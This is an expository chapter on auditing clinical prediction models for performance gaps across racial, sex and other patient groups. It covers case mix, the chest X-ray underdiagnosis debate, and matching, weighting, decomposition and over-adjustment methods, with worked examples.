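A recent audit shows how hard it is to interpret sensitivity when prevalence differs. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used 376,211 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Their model predicts admission from information available on arrival, such as the main complaint, vital signs, age and urgency. They trained one version with race as an input and one without, and the table shows the one without. The positive predictive values are calculated from the published admission rates, sensitivity and specificity.

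| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rate | 43.5% | 28.4% | 25.1% | 31.1% |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 54% | 49% | 58% |
| Specificity | 83% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 74% | 65% | 62% | 72% |

As in the example of groups A and B, the groups with lower admission rates had lower sensitivity and higher specificity. The model was generally well calibrated for all groups, although it overestimated the risk of patients with the highest predictions. Case mix could therefore explain much of the gap in sensitivity.

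Differences in admission rate probably don't explain all the differences in the model's performance. Black patients had only a slightly lower admission rate than Asian patients, but the model's sensitivity and specificity were both lower for Black patients. Moving the threshold could not produce this pattern, because it would raise one measure and lower the other. Either Black patients' risks were less spread out, or the model predicted their admissions less well. The expected sensitivity and model-based AUC for each group would help distinguish these explanations, but the study reports neither.

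Licoppe and colleagues did not compare patients with the same complaint or urgency. They made the racial groups equal in size by randomly duplicating patients, and they shuffled the race labels, but both steps were meant to test what happens when race is an input. Duplicating patients at random doesn't change a group's case mix. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to favour specificity over sensitivity for Hispanic patients because of the unequal admission rates. They also mention causes that the data don't capture, such as insurance, housing and clinicians' biases.

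Adding race as an input barely changed the overall AUC (from 0.838 to 0.839), but it moved two measures of fairness in opposite directions. Sensitivity fell to 43% for Black patients and 39% for Hispanic patients, so the gap between White and Hispanic patients grew from 16 to 26 points. The gap in positive predictive value between the same two groups shrank from 13 points to 4. If an auditor looked at only one of these measures, their conclusion about whether adding race made the model fairer would depend on which one they chose.

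The sensitivity figures seem more important because the researchers warn that underestimating the need for admission could delay it. However, the model predicts doctors' decisions, not medical need. If doctors admitted Hispanic patients less readily than equally ill White patients, even perfect predictions would repeat the disparity.

### The chest X-ray dispute

The longest-running argument over whether such gaps come from the model or the patients concerns chest X-rays. It matters for a large share of medical AI. By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 AI-enabled devices, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

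Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections totalling 707,626 images. The models looked for diseases and labelled images that seemed to show none "no finding". They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of images with a recorded disease that the model labelled "no finding". In the Boston collection, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

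Overdiagnosis, where the model reports disease in a healthy patient, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers argued that random errors would have raised both rates, so the models must be selectively marking these groups as healthy. But case mix can also produce this pattern. In the example of groups A and B, the model misses a larger share of B's sick patients and raises false alarms for a smaller share of B's healthy patients, even though all of its risk estimates are correct.

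The care setting also affected which patients the comparison by race included. According to the paper, the Boston collection recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 images from patients seen only in the emergency department lacked this information.

#### Three kinds of shift

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the study could not show what caused the gaps. They described three ways in which the data could differ between groups:

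- Population shift: the groups differ in characteristics such as age.
- Prevalence shift: diseases are more common in one group than in another.
- Annotation shift: similar images get different labels, for example because doctors overlook a disease more often in one group.

Under the first two shifts, the link between image and disease can be the same for everyone, but a single threshold will still produce different error rates across groups. Both shifts seemed to be present. In the Stanford collection, 21% of Black women under 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 15% of White women under 40. Among women over 40, the figures were 9% for Black women and 7% for White women.

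Annotation shift is harder to deal with because the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. A model that repeats doctors' oversights will look accurate, and one that spots the disease they missed will seem to overdiagnose. The labels were also noisy, since software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. Bernhardt and colleagues argued only that this test could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data, not that the models were fair.

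Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues made a second critique in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), and the journal published a joint reply to both critiques. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection in their 2021 paper. They argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if prevalence differs, because the patients whom the model misses more often are worse off whatever the reason. This is a good argument for measuring the gap, but it doesn't show how to close it. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds can correct for population and prevalence shift, whereas annotation shift requires new labels.

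#### Balancing age and prevalence

Two of the critics then tested another model and addressed part of their own objection. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues resampled the Stanford test images to match the groups on age and disease prevalence. They tested a foundation model, a large model that other developers can adapt to their own tasks, and measured performance as sensitivity minus the false positive rate.

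Performance was still about 11% lower than the average across groups for Black patients in detecting fluid around the lungs, and about 7% lower for women on the "no finding" label. Differences in age and prevalence can't explain these gaps, though differences in severity or labelling could. A conventional model trained on the Stanford images had smaller gaps on the same test. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, because both models were tested on the same patients and labels.

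#### How the image was taken

The direction in which an X-ray is taken, called the projection, is partly a stand-in for visit type and severity. Patients who can stand usually have the image taken from back to front, while those too ill to stand have it taken from front to back, often in an emergency department or intensive care unit. Neither age nor prevalence captures where and how the X-ray was taken.

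*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) measured how closely projection is tied to recorded disease in 112,104 images from the US National Institutes of Health. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.3 times as high in front-to-back images. The odds were 1.7 times as high for fluid around the lungs and 1.2 times as high for an enlarged heart. Some of the difference is technical, since front-to-back images magnify the heart, but much of the rest is probably because patients imaged this way are sicker. The data contained no measure of severity, so Yayan could not separate the two effects. He recommends reporting a model's performance separately for each projection.

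Researchers had found that models can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter used two popular X-ray collections to show that technical details of how an image was taken and processed influence these predictions, partly because the details differed between racial groups in the original data. A calibration method that corrected for such differences without using demographic information reduced the underdiagnosis gap. At least part of the gap therefore depended on how the images were taken, although many other factors probably contribute.

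#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Comparing a model with radiologists on the same images is another way to hold case mix fixed. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model trained on X-rays and their written reports without separate disease labels. On 666 Stanford images, the model's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions, and it performed about as well as three radiologists or better. But its gaps in underdiagnosis by sex, age and race were larger than the radiologists' for all three conditions.

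If one group's disease were simply harder to see, the radiologists should have done worse on that group too. This makes case mix a less convincing explanation for the model's larger gaps, but it doesn't rule it out. The size of a gap also depends on the threshold, and the radiologists may in effect have used a different one. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the study's p-values suggest. Some are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which 666 images can hardly support. The researchers probably treated 1,000 resamplings of the same images as independent data.

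Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether models perform differently across racial groups because they use race. They analysed 230,697 images from the Boston collection with nine models. For each model and finding, they measured the gap in AUC between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups, which averaged 0.069. In six of the models, they then removed the information about race that a linear classifier could use. The average gap in those models hardly changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. More complex methods could still recover race from the remaining information, so the test rules out only linear use of race as the cause.

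Kim and colleagues think the gaps mostly reflect differences in the patients' findings. The share of images with a given finding differed by up to 20 percentage points between racial groups. AUC averaged over all findings was nearly the same for every group, between 0.752 and 0.767. The difference between the best and worst of four groups also tends to be large by chance when some groups are small, and the study's minimum group size was 30 images.

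Gaps were larger once the researchers applied a threshold. Specificity differed by 14 to 17 points between groups defined by age or race, while AUC differed by only 0.05 to 0.07. Groups A and B differed similarly, by 22 points in specificity and 0.05 in AUC. That similarity is consistent with a case-mix explanation but doesn't establish it. About 60% of the Boston images were taken front to back on portable machines, and the researchers did not analyze them separately. A more decisive test would compare patients of similar age within each projection, using labels that radiologists had checked, and report calibration alongside sensitivity.

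## Matching and weighting when visit type is not enough

Two patients in the same clinic can differ in age, severity, other illnesses and medication, and any of these can affect how often a model errs. Dividing each visit type by all of these features would leave most strata empty, since ten yes-or-no features and six visit types give 6,144 combinations. Matching and weighting avoid this by reducing the features to a single number for each patient.

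Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced the propensity score in 1983 for studies that compare treated and untreated people without an experiment. In an audit, it is the probability that a patient belongs to a particular group, given the patient's features.

### Matching similar patients

To compare a small patient group with a larger one, an auditor takes four steps:

1. Fit a model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts group membership from visit type, age, diagnoses and any other features the auditor wants to hold fixed. Its output is the propensity score.
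2. Pair each patient in the smaller group with the patient in the larger group who has the closest score.
3. Check that the matched groups really have similar features.
4. Compare the audited model's performance in the matched groups.

The third step is necessary because patients with the same propensity score are not always alike. A young patient with severe pain and an older patient with mild pain could be equally likely to belong to the smaller group. These differences should balance out over many pairs, but only if the propensity model is adequate. The check should cover the spread of each feature as well as its average, because a group with more varied risks tends to have a higher AUC.

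### An opioid model that did better for Black patients

Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, used matching to investigate why their model performed better for Black patients than for White patients. The model predicts which patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. The data covered 24,040 patients in Michigan, of whom 21,482 were White and 1,175 were Black. The model's AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients. The researchers had expected it to do worse for Black patients, who were less than 5% of the sample and who, according to earlier research, have worse access to opioids.

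Pain scores and neighbourhood disadvantage varied more among Black patients than among White patients. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, the middle half of Black patients scored between 0 and 6, compared with 0 to 4 for White patients. To find out whether such differences explained the gap, the researchers left the model unchanged and matched White patients in the test data to Black patients on gender and all the predictors from this model and a second opioid model.

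| White patients in the comparison | White AUC (95% interval) | Gap from the Black AUC of 0.926 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) | 0.066 |
| Two matched to each Black patient | 0.89 (0.86–0.93) | About 0.04 |
| One matched to each Black patient | 0.88 (0.83–0.94) | About 0.05 |

The original gap was statistically significant (p = 0.004), and neither of the matched gaps was. But matching one White patient to each Black patient discards about 95% of the White patients, which makes any gap harder to detect. Judging by the published intervals, it raised the standard error of the gap from about 0.024 to 0.036. Even an unchanged gap of 0.066 would then have been only 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is not significant at the 5% level. With two White patients per Black patient, a gap of 0.066 would still have been significant, so the narrowing of the gap contributed to the loss of significance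 in that comparison.

Matching therefore removed between a third and a half of the gap, but this estimate is uncertain. Both intervals for the matched White patients include the original 0.86, so chance could have produced the increase. Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patient characteristics are sufficient to explain much of the gap. The loss of significance is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. Comparing each group's AUC with its model-based AUC (the value expected if the predicted risks were correct) would have tested the same explanation without discarding any patients.

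The researchers also found that the model's predicted risks were distributed similarly in Black patients and matched White patients. They see this as a sign that the matching worked, since they had not matched on the outcome. The check is useful, but the model calculates its predictions from the same features the researchers matched on, so matching should have made the distributions more similar whether or not the predictions were accurate.

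Other results are mostly consistent with the main one. Sensitivity, positive predictive value and three other measures were also more favourable for Black patients, and these gaps narrowed after matching. Specificity was lower for Black patients, possibly because a larger share of them became persistent users (26% against 20%). Gaps also narrowed when the researchers retrained the model on matched data.

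The second model predicts new persistent use among patients who had not recently taken opioids. Its AUC was 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients, and matching again narrowed the gap. But the original gap was not significant (p = 0.075), and the patients were a subset of the same Michigan cohort, so this result adds only a little support.

Ladhania and colleagues point out that it is better to belong to a group with uniformly low risk, and therefore a low AUC, than to one with widely varying risks. An auditor who saw only the original figures might miss this and conclude that the model served White patients worse. They recommend publishing a matched analysis alongside any comparison of AUC between groups. They also suggest that the greater variety among Black patients may reflect "upstream bias", such as unequal care that affected the data before anyone trained a model. Matching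 can't test this, because it shows only that the groups' features differ, not why. The researchers accept that their results are consistent with such bias but don't prove it.

### A kidney injury model whose gap remained

Ladhania and colleagues contrast their result with a study of a kidney injury model in which matching did not reduce the gap between the sexes. Cao (2024) describes that study in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*. Cao rebuilt a Google DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from 278,813 patients of the US veterans' health system. Men made up 94% of the veterans' system patients in the original study. When Cao tested the model at the University of Michigan, where patients were more evenly split between men and women, it ranked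 women's risks poorly and was poorly calibrated for them.

The matching in this study selected Michigan women who resembled the women in the veterans' data, rather than pairing women with men. Its purpose was to test whether the model did badly because the two groups of women differed. Security rules kept the two datasets apart, so Cao could match only four summary figures: average age and the proportions who were White, had chronic kidney disease and had heart failure. Cao concluded that neither patient characteristics nor a small sample could simply explain the poor performance.

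This is weak evidence against case mix. The model used 1,467 predictors, and matching four averages or proportions does little to equalise the spread of risk. Two groups of women can both have an average age of 60 when everyone in one is about 60 and the other is half 40-year-olds and half 80-year-olds. The comparison also can't show what would happen if women and men had the same features, which is what auditors of the sex gap need to know.

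Cao trained the model further on Michigan data, which partly corrected the difference between the sexes. The extra training changed the model but not the patients, so at least part of the difference depended on the model.

Later studies suggest that kidney injury is not inherently harder to predict in women. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reports an AUC of about 0.82 to 0.84 for both sexes in intensive care. In *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*, researchers trained models on one sex, tested them on the other, and found no problem after correcting for differences in how common kidney injury was. Both studies cover only intensive care, so the gap could still exist on ordinary wards.

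### Weighting the whole population

Weighting keeps every patient but counts some more than others. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Pfohl and colleagues, proposes comparing each group with a version of the whole population that has the same features as the group. The auditor first chooses a control variable $V$, which can be a single feature such as visit type or many features together. A second model then estimates each patient's probability of belonging to group $a$ given $V$, which is the propensity score again. Every patient in the population, including the members of group $a$, gets a weight proportional to this probability:

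$$w_i = P(A = a \mid V_i), \qquad M_a = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's result for patient $i$, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and $M_a$ is the weighted performance. The auditor subtracts $M_a$ from the group's actual performance. If the difference is no larger than chance would produce, $V$ accounts for the gap between the group and the population.

The earlier hypothetical example with 1,000 visits per group shows how this works when $V$ is visit type. Group B made 400 of the 1,200 primary care visits and 600 of the 800 psychiatry visits.

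| | Primary care | Psychiatry | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by both groups | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Weight (B's share of visits) | 1/3 | 3/4 | |
| Weighted visits | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Miss rate, both groups together | 10.7% | 32.3% | 19.3% unweighted, 23.6% weighted |
| Miss rate, group B | 12% | 33% | 24.6% |

The weights adjust the population's visit mix to match B's, which is 40% primary care and 60% psychiatry. B's miss rate is 5.3 percentage points higher than the population's before weighting and 1.0 point higher afterwards. With one categorical control variable, weighting is the same as standardising to B's mix. Its advantage is that the same formula also works with fifty features, some of them continuous.

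The remaining gap is 1.0 point, compared with 2.6 points when A was standardised to B's mix. It is smaller because the population includes B's own visits, which make up three quarters of all psychiatry visits, so B is partly being compared with itself. The 1.0-point figure therefore does not measure the gap between A and B.

To compare A and B directly, the auditor can weight only A's visits, each by the probability that it belongs to B divided by the probability that it belongs to A. In the example, this again gives 2.6 points. But these weights can become extreme. If A's patients make only 1% of the visits to a clinic, each of those visits counts 99 times, and one unusual case can change the result. Pfohl and colleagues prefer weights based on the whole population because a probability can't exceed 1.

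They also describe an alternative by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) for comparing two groups. It reweights both groups to a shared distribution that concentrates on the kinds of patients found in both:

$$q(v) \propto \frac{P(v \mid A)\, P(v \mid B)}{P(v \mid A) + P(v \mid B)}$$

If one group never attends a clinic, the numerator is zero and the clinic drops out of the comparison. In the example, the shared mix is 64% primary care and 36% psychiatry, and the gap between A and B is 2.4 points. When the groups are of equal size, as here, the Mantel-Haenszel method for differences in percentage points uses the same relative weights. The result is stable, but it describes only the kinds of patients found in both groups. An auditor should therefore report how many patients from each group have little weight, especially if the model does worst at a clinic that serves mainly one group.

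### Which variable to hold fixed

Auditors can hold fixed the patients' features, the outcome or the model's risk score. Pfohl and colleagues worked out when each choice should make a gap disappear.

| Held fixed | The gap should disappear if |
|---|---|
| Features | Patients with the same features have the same risk in every group, and the model does not use group membership |
| Outcome | The condition is more common in one group, but patients with it have similar features in every group, as do patients without it, and the model does not use group membership |
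| Risk score | Patients with the same score have the same chance of having the condition in every group |

Holding features fixed also works for a model that uses group membership, if its predictions are the best possible. An auditor who holds the risk score fixed is testing whether the groups have the same calibration curve. Doing so would remove the gap in sensitivity in the earlier example of a model that got every risk right.

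Whether to adjust for features or for the outcome depends on how the groups differ. If one psychiatry clinic sees more severe depression than another, and severity predicts the outcome equally well in both, adjusting for features is the right choice. If depression is more common at one clinic but looks the same in both, adjusting for the outcome is the right choice. If patients in one group describe the same depression differently, neither adjustment will remove the gap.

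The researchers tested these rules in seven simulated settings, each with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases. The results generally agreed with the theory. Holding features fixed removed the gap in prediction error only when risk depended on features in the same way in both groups, or when the groups had almost no features in common. Holding the outcome fixed removed the gap only when the groups differed solely in how common the outcome was and the model did not use group membership.

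Weighting can mislead auditors when the groups have almost no features in common. Suppose nearly every patient with limited English has an interpreter and almost no one else does, and an auditor includes the presence of an interpreter in $V$. Patients with limited English then get weights near 1 and everyone else gets weights near 0, so the weighted population is almost identical to the limited-English group. The gap will vanish however badly the model performs for these patients. A propensity model that predicts group membership almost perfectly is a sign of this problem.

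Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on US census survey data from California, comparing six racial and ethnic groups. One model predicted whether about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. For income, people's features explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race or ethnicity to the model improved its predictions only slightly. For insurance, features generally did not explain the differences, and adding race or ethnicity improved performance for nearly every group. People with the same recorded features but different race or ethnicity therefore seem to have had different chances of being insured. An audit that looked only at performance by group would not have revealed this.

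These rules assume that the audit data represent the patients hospitals will use the model for. If inclusion in the data depends on both the outcome and the patient's group, a model's risk scores can be equally accurate for every group in the audit but not in the full population. This could happen, for example, if the data included only confirmed diagnoses and doctors confirmed the condition less often in one group.

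### Dividing a gap among many features

Weighting shows whether a set of features accounts for a gap, but not which of them matters. The decomposition by Feng and colleagues, which traced most of a readmission model's drop in accuracy to differences in the patients' characteristics, can go further. It first moves from one population to the other in three steps and measures the change in performance at each:

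1. Change the baseline variables, such as age and sex, to match the second population.
2. Change the other features, such as diagnoses, among patients with the same baseline variables.
3. Change how the outcome depends on all of these features.

The three changes add up to the whole gap. To compare patient groups, an auditor could use group A as the first population and group B as the second, and include visit type among the features in the second step.

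The method then uses Shapley values to divide the second and third components among single variables. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a payoff among players who achieved it together. Suppose visit type alone explains 60% of the variation in a component, severity alone explains 50%, and the two together explain 80%. Visit type adds 60 points if the auditor enters it first and 30 if severity comes first, so its Shapley value is the average, 45. Severity gets 35. Averaging avoids giving all the credit for the overlap to whichever variable the auditor enters first.

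In the readmission example, the model used 4 demographic variables and 16 diagnoses. The averages of nearly all these variables differed significantly between heart failure patients and general patients, so comparing averages did not help find the cause. The decomposition gave the most weight to two diagnoses: conditions caused by drugs or toxic substances, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. Most other variables contributed little or nothing. The hospital's doctors found this plausible because substance use was a major cause of heart failure there, and more than 80% of their heart failure patients reported current or past use. With 3,750 records from each population, the researchers could not tell which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

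The results depend on assumptions about how variables affect each other. To calculate a diagnosis's contribution, the method assumes that the diagnosis changes first and that the other features follow from it in the usual way. That assumption would be doubtful for visit type if severity determines which clinic a patient attends. Like Kitagawa's formula, the method doesn't cover AUC, which Feng and colleagues leave to future work.

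A variable can also stand out because hospitals recorded it differently. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related test that searches for subgroups with a large drop in performance and then for variables that could explain it. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and performance drop in advance. The test finds a candidate subgroup in one part of the data and checks it in another, which prevents the search itself from creating a false alarm.

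The researchers applied the test to a readmission model that had moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The variable that best explained the problem was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that these visits were counted differently in the two hospitals' data, which had looked like a difference in case mix. After they corrected the count, the change in patients' features no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. An auditor should therefore check that the records define emergency visits the same way for everyone before attributing a gap to them.

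### A badly trained model can pass

Even if visit type or other features account for the whole gap, the model may still be at fault. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their weighted comparison can't distinguish errors that even the best possible model would make from errors due to a poor fit. If a model doesn't use group membership, and risk depends on features in the same way in every group, then holding features fixed removes the gap however poorly the model fits.

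In the first hypothetical example, the model missed 10% of primary care cases and 30% of psychiatry cases in both groups, so the whole 8-point gap came from group B's larger share of psychiatry visits. Matching and weighting would lead to the same conclusion as standardisation.

Now suppose that the model misses so many psychiatry cases because its developers trained it on very few psychiatry visits, and that it would miss only 15% if they had trained it on enough.

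| Model | Miss rate in psychiatry | A's pooled rate | B's pooled rate | Pooled gap | Gap within visit types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on few psychiatry visits | 30% | 14% | 22% | 8 points | 0 |
| Trained on enough psychiatry visits | 15% | 11% | 13% | 2 points | 0 |
| Marks every psychiatry patient negative | 100% | 28% | 64% | 36 points | 0 |

Better training would remove 6 of the 8 points without any change in where patients go for care. It would prevent 90 misses per 1,000 of B's cases and 30 per 1,000 of A's. In the extreme case in the last row, the model never detects the condition in psychiatry. It would miss almost two thirds of B's cases, and an auditor who held visit type fixed would still find no gap.

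Holding the risk score fixed has a similar weakness, because a model can be well calibrated for both groups and still fail to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

Developers can test whether poor training is part of the cause by adding psychiatry visits to the training data, or by training a separate model on psychiatry visits alone, and then measuring the miss rate on new psychiatry patients. If the miss rate falls, the original model had not learnt something it could have. If it doesn't, psychiatry cases may be harder to recognise, or the records may lack the information needed. An outside auditor who can't retrain the model could instead give the same records to psychiatrists. If the psychiatrists detect many of the cases that the model misses, the records contain enough information and the model is failing to use it.

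## When visit type is itself a result of unequal access

Standardisation, matching and weighting on visit type compare patients who had the same type of visit. They do not account for why one group's patients had that type of visit more often.

### Two explanations for the same visits

Suppose a larger share of group B's cases than of group A's occur in the emergency department, where the model misses cases more often. One explanation is that B's patients have more sudden illnesses or prefer not to make appointments. Either would lead to more emergency visits, which make errors more likely. Visit type is then a confounder, and most people would not call the difference in visits unfair.

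The other explanation is that B's patients have less access to care. They may lack insurance, live far from a clinic, have doctors who seldom refer them to specialists, or face discrimination when they ask for an appointment. Visit type is then a mediator, because group membership affects access, access determines the type of visit, and that type of visit makes an error more likely.

Either explanation can produce any set of audit data, which consist of each group's share of each visit type and the model's error rate for each group within each type. Collecting more visits would make these numbers more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as whether B's emergency visits fall after a clinic opens nearby, or whether patients say they tried and failed to get an appointment.

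Visit type often reflects both patients' preferences and unequal access to care. *Racial, Ethnic, and Nativity Differences in Mental Health Visits to Primary Care* notes that primary care is often easier to reach than a mental health specialist and may carry less stigma. A patient who sees a family doctor for depression may therefore be avoiding stigma, or may have found no psychiatrist with an available appointment, and the visit record would look the same in either case.

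There is good evidence that access partly determines which hospitals patients use. Kung and colleagues classified 680 of 2,420 American hospitals as serving a disproportionate number of Black, Hispanic, other minority or low-income patients. These hospitals' official quality ratings were 0.57 to 0.87 stars lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than other hospitals'. Few patients would choose a worse hospital if a better one were equally available, so preference is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

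### What adjusting for visit type leaves out

Over-adjustment means holding fixed a variable that carries part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. An analyst who adjusts for visit type learns whether the model errs more for one group within the same type of visit, but could miss that the group is served worse overall. In the earlier example where the model missed 14% of A's cases and 22% of B's, the adjusted gap is zero, yet the model still misses 80 more of B's cases per 1,000.

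A survey analysis by Wang and colleagues shows how this can affect conclusions about access to care. Among American adults who had recently seen a health professional, 16.3% of African American, 14.9% of Hispanic and 8.6% of White respondents had been unable to get medical care at some point in the past year. After adjustment for health, insurance, income and other characteristics, Hispanic and White respondents no longer differed significantly on any of six measures of access, and African American and White respondents differed on only one.

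Insurance, however, predicted all six measures. The odds of being unable to get medical care were about eight times as high for uninsured people as for those with private insurance. If Hispanic people get less care partly because fewer of them have insurance, adjusting for insurance removes a real obstacle to care from the comparison. The adjusted results are also imprecise. Hispanic respondents had an odds ratio of 1.31 for being unable to get care, with an interval from 0.72 to 2.37, so their odds could have been more than double those of White respondents even after adjustment.

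### Which differences count as a disparity

Researchers who want to avoid over-adjustment often rely on the Institute of Medicine's definition of a disparity. That definition has two versions, and the one given earlier is the broader. The institute's 2003 report, *Unequal Treatment*, defines disparities more narrowly, as racial or ethnic differences in the quality of care that do not result from clinical need, patients' preferences, the appropriateness of the treatment or "access-related factors". Read literally, this definition excludes differences due to insurance or income. Congress had asked the institute to look for differences that access did not explain.

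The committee was uneasy about this restriction. It called attempts to separate access from quality "an artificial exercise" and described access as probably the most significant barrier to equitable care. It also defined preference narrowly, as a choice based on a full and accurate understanding of the options, so a patient who declines a referral because nobody explained it has not expressed a preference.

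McGuire, Alegria and colleagues (2006) used the broader reading, which counts all differences in care as disparities except those due to health status and preferences. This reading later became common in research. Analysts who use it adjust for health but not for income, education or insurance. If a group gets less care because it is poorer, the shortfall counts as a disparity.

In a hypothetical audit, a model misses 10% of cases in clinics and 25% in the emergency department, whatever the patient's group or severity. Patients in group B are more often severely ill than those in group A. They also use the emergency department more than equally ill patients in group A.

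| | Group A | Group B | B's severity with A's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are severe | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Severe cases seen in the emergency department | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Mild cases seen in the emergency department | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| All cases seen in the emergency department | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Miss rate | 13.0% | 17.5% | 14.5% |

The pooled gap is 4.5 percentage points. B's more severe illness accounts for 1.5 points, and the other 3.0 arise because B's patients end up in the emergency department more often than equally ill patients in A. On the broader reading, those 3.0 points are the disparity, but an auditor who adjusted for visit type would report zero.

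The last column standardises by severity and lets visit type follow from it. This requires a reliable record of severity, which many audits lack. It also attributes the extra emergency visits to unequal access, although some could reflect patients' preferences.

### Methods that adjust for illness but not for income

With many measures of health and wealth, a table like this becomes impractical. Researchers have developed two main alternatives.

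Rank-and-replace works in four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome, such as spending on mental health care, from race, health and socioeconomic position.
2. Rank the patients in each racial group by health.
3. Give each minority patient the health score of the White patient with the same rank. For example, the patient at the 30th percentile of the Black group gets the score of the patient at the 30th percentile of the White group.
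4. Predict the outcome again, leaving each patient's income, education and insurance unchanged, and compare the groups.

The result estimates how much care minority patients would receive if they were as healthy as White patients but kept their own income and insurance. McGuire and colleagues applied their definition to outpatient mental health care and found larger disparities than other common methods produced, because their figures included the effects of income and similar factors. Lê Cook, McGuire and Lock (2010), in *Comparing Methods of Racial and Ethnic Disparities Measurement across Different Settings*, found that rank-and-replace and a method based on propensity scores gave similar results, and that both gave larger disparities than the effect of race that remained after full adjustment.

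Propensity scores have a drawback here, because health and income are related. If an analyst weights White patients to be as ill as Black patients, the weighted White group usually becomes poorer too, and part of the income difference disappears from the comparison. Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, proposes to undo this by "deweighting". The analyst calculates two propensity scores for each patient. One, $e(x)$, is the probability of belonging to the minority group given both health and socioeconomic position. The other, $e(s)$, uses socioeconomic position alone. To make the comparison for the minority group's own patients, each White patient gets the weight

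$$w = \frac{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))}{e(s)\,/\,(1-e(s))}$$

Suppose a White patient's estimated probability of being Black is 40% on the full score and 20% on education and income alone. The patient's weight is the ratio of the corresponding odds, 0.67 / 0.25, or about 2.7. The patient counts heavily because their health is typical of Black patients with the same education and income. The weighted White group keeps its own levels of education and income, but at each level its patients are as ill as Black patients at that level.

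Choi tried the method on 5,380 intensive care patients, 920 of them Black, to see whether Black patients were less likely to receive right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to measure pressures. Before adjustment, Black patients were 1.9 percentage points less likely to receive it. After adjustment for everything, they were 1.5 points more likely. With deweighting, they were 0.4 points less likely.

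Over-adjustment could produce this reversal, but these data can't establish that the gap reversed. Every interval included zero, and the one for the deweighted gap ran from −4.1 to 3.4 points. When Choi used all patients' illnesses as the reference instead of Black patients' illnesses, deweighting gave a gap of −2.4 points, larger than the unadjusted gap.

An auditor could use the same weights with insurance or income as the socioeconomic variable. The auditor should then leave visit type out of both scores, because including it would hold fixed something that access affects.

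### Deciding what is fair to adjust for

The methods above require someone to sort variables into fair and unfair sources of difference. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls a variable "allowable" if adjusting for it is justified. He measures disparity by directly standardising each group to the mix of all patients, using only the allowable variables as strata. All other variables, including insurance, can differ between the groups and contribute to the disparity.

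Jackson's main example is a health system that wants to reduce racial disparities in blood pressure control. Age is usually an allowable adjustment because nobody can change it and because leaving it out could hide a problem. Black patients in the United States are on average younger than White patients, and younger people control their blood pressure more easily, so an unadjusted comparison would make Black patients' care look better than it is. Existing diabetes is harder to classify. A clinic can't undo a patient's history, which suggests adjusting for diabetes. The reasons not to adjust are that Black patients may have more chronic illness because they lacked care earlier, and that a good clinic can adapt treatment to the illness.

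For treatment decisions, Jackson appeals to norms that society already accepts. Doctors may consider a patient's blood pressure and diabetes when prescribing, but not income. The purpose of the measurement also matters. If a regulator ranked clinics without adjusting for how ill their patients are, clinics that serve disadvantaged people would score badly and might start avoiding complicated patients. A software company judged only on pooled gaps might similarly avoid hospitals whose patients make the hardest kinds of visit.

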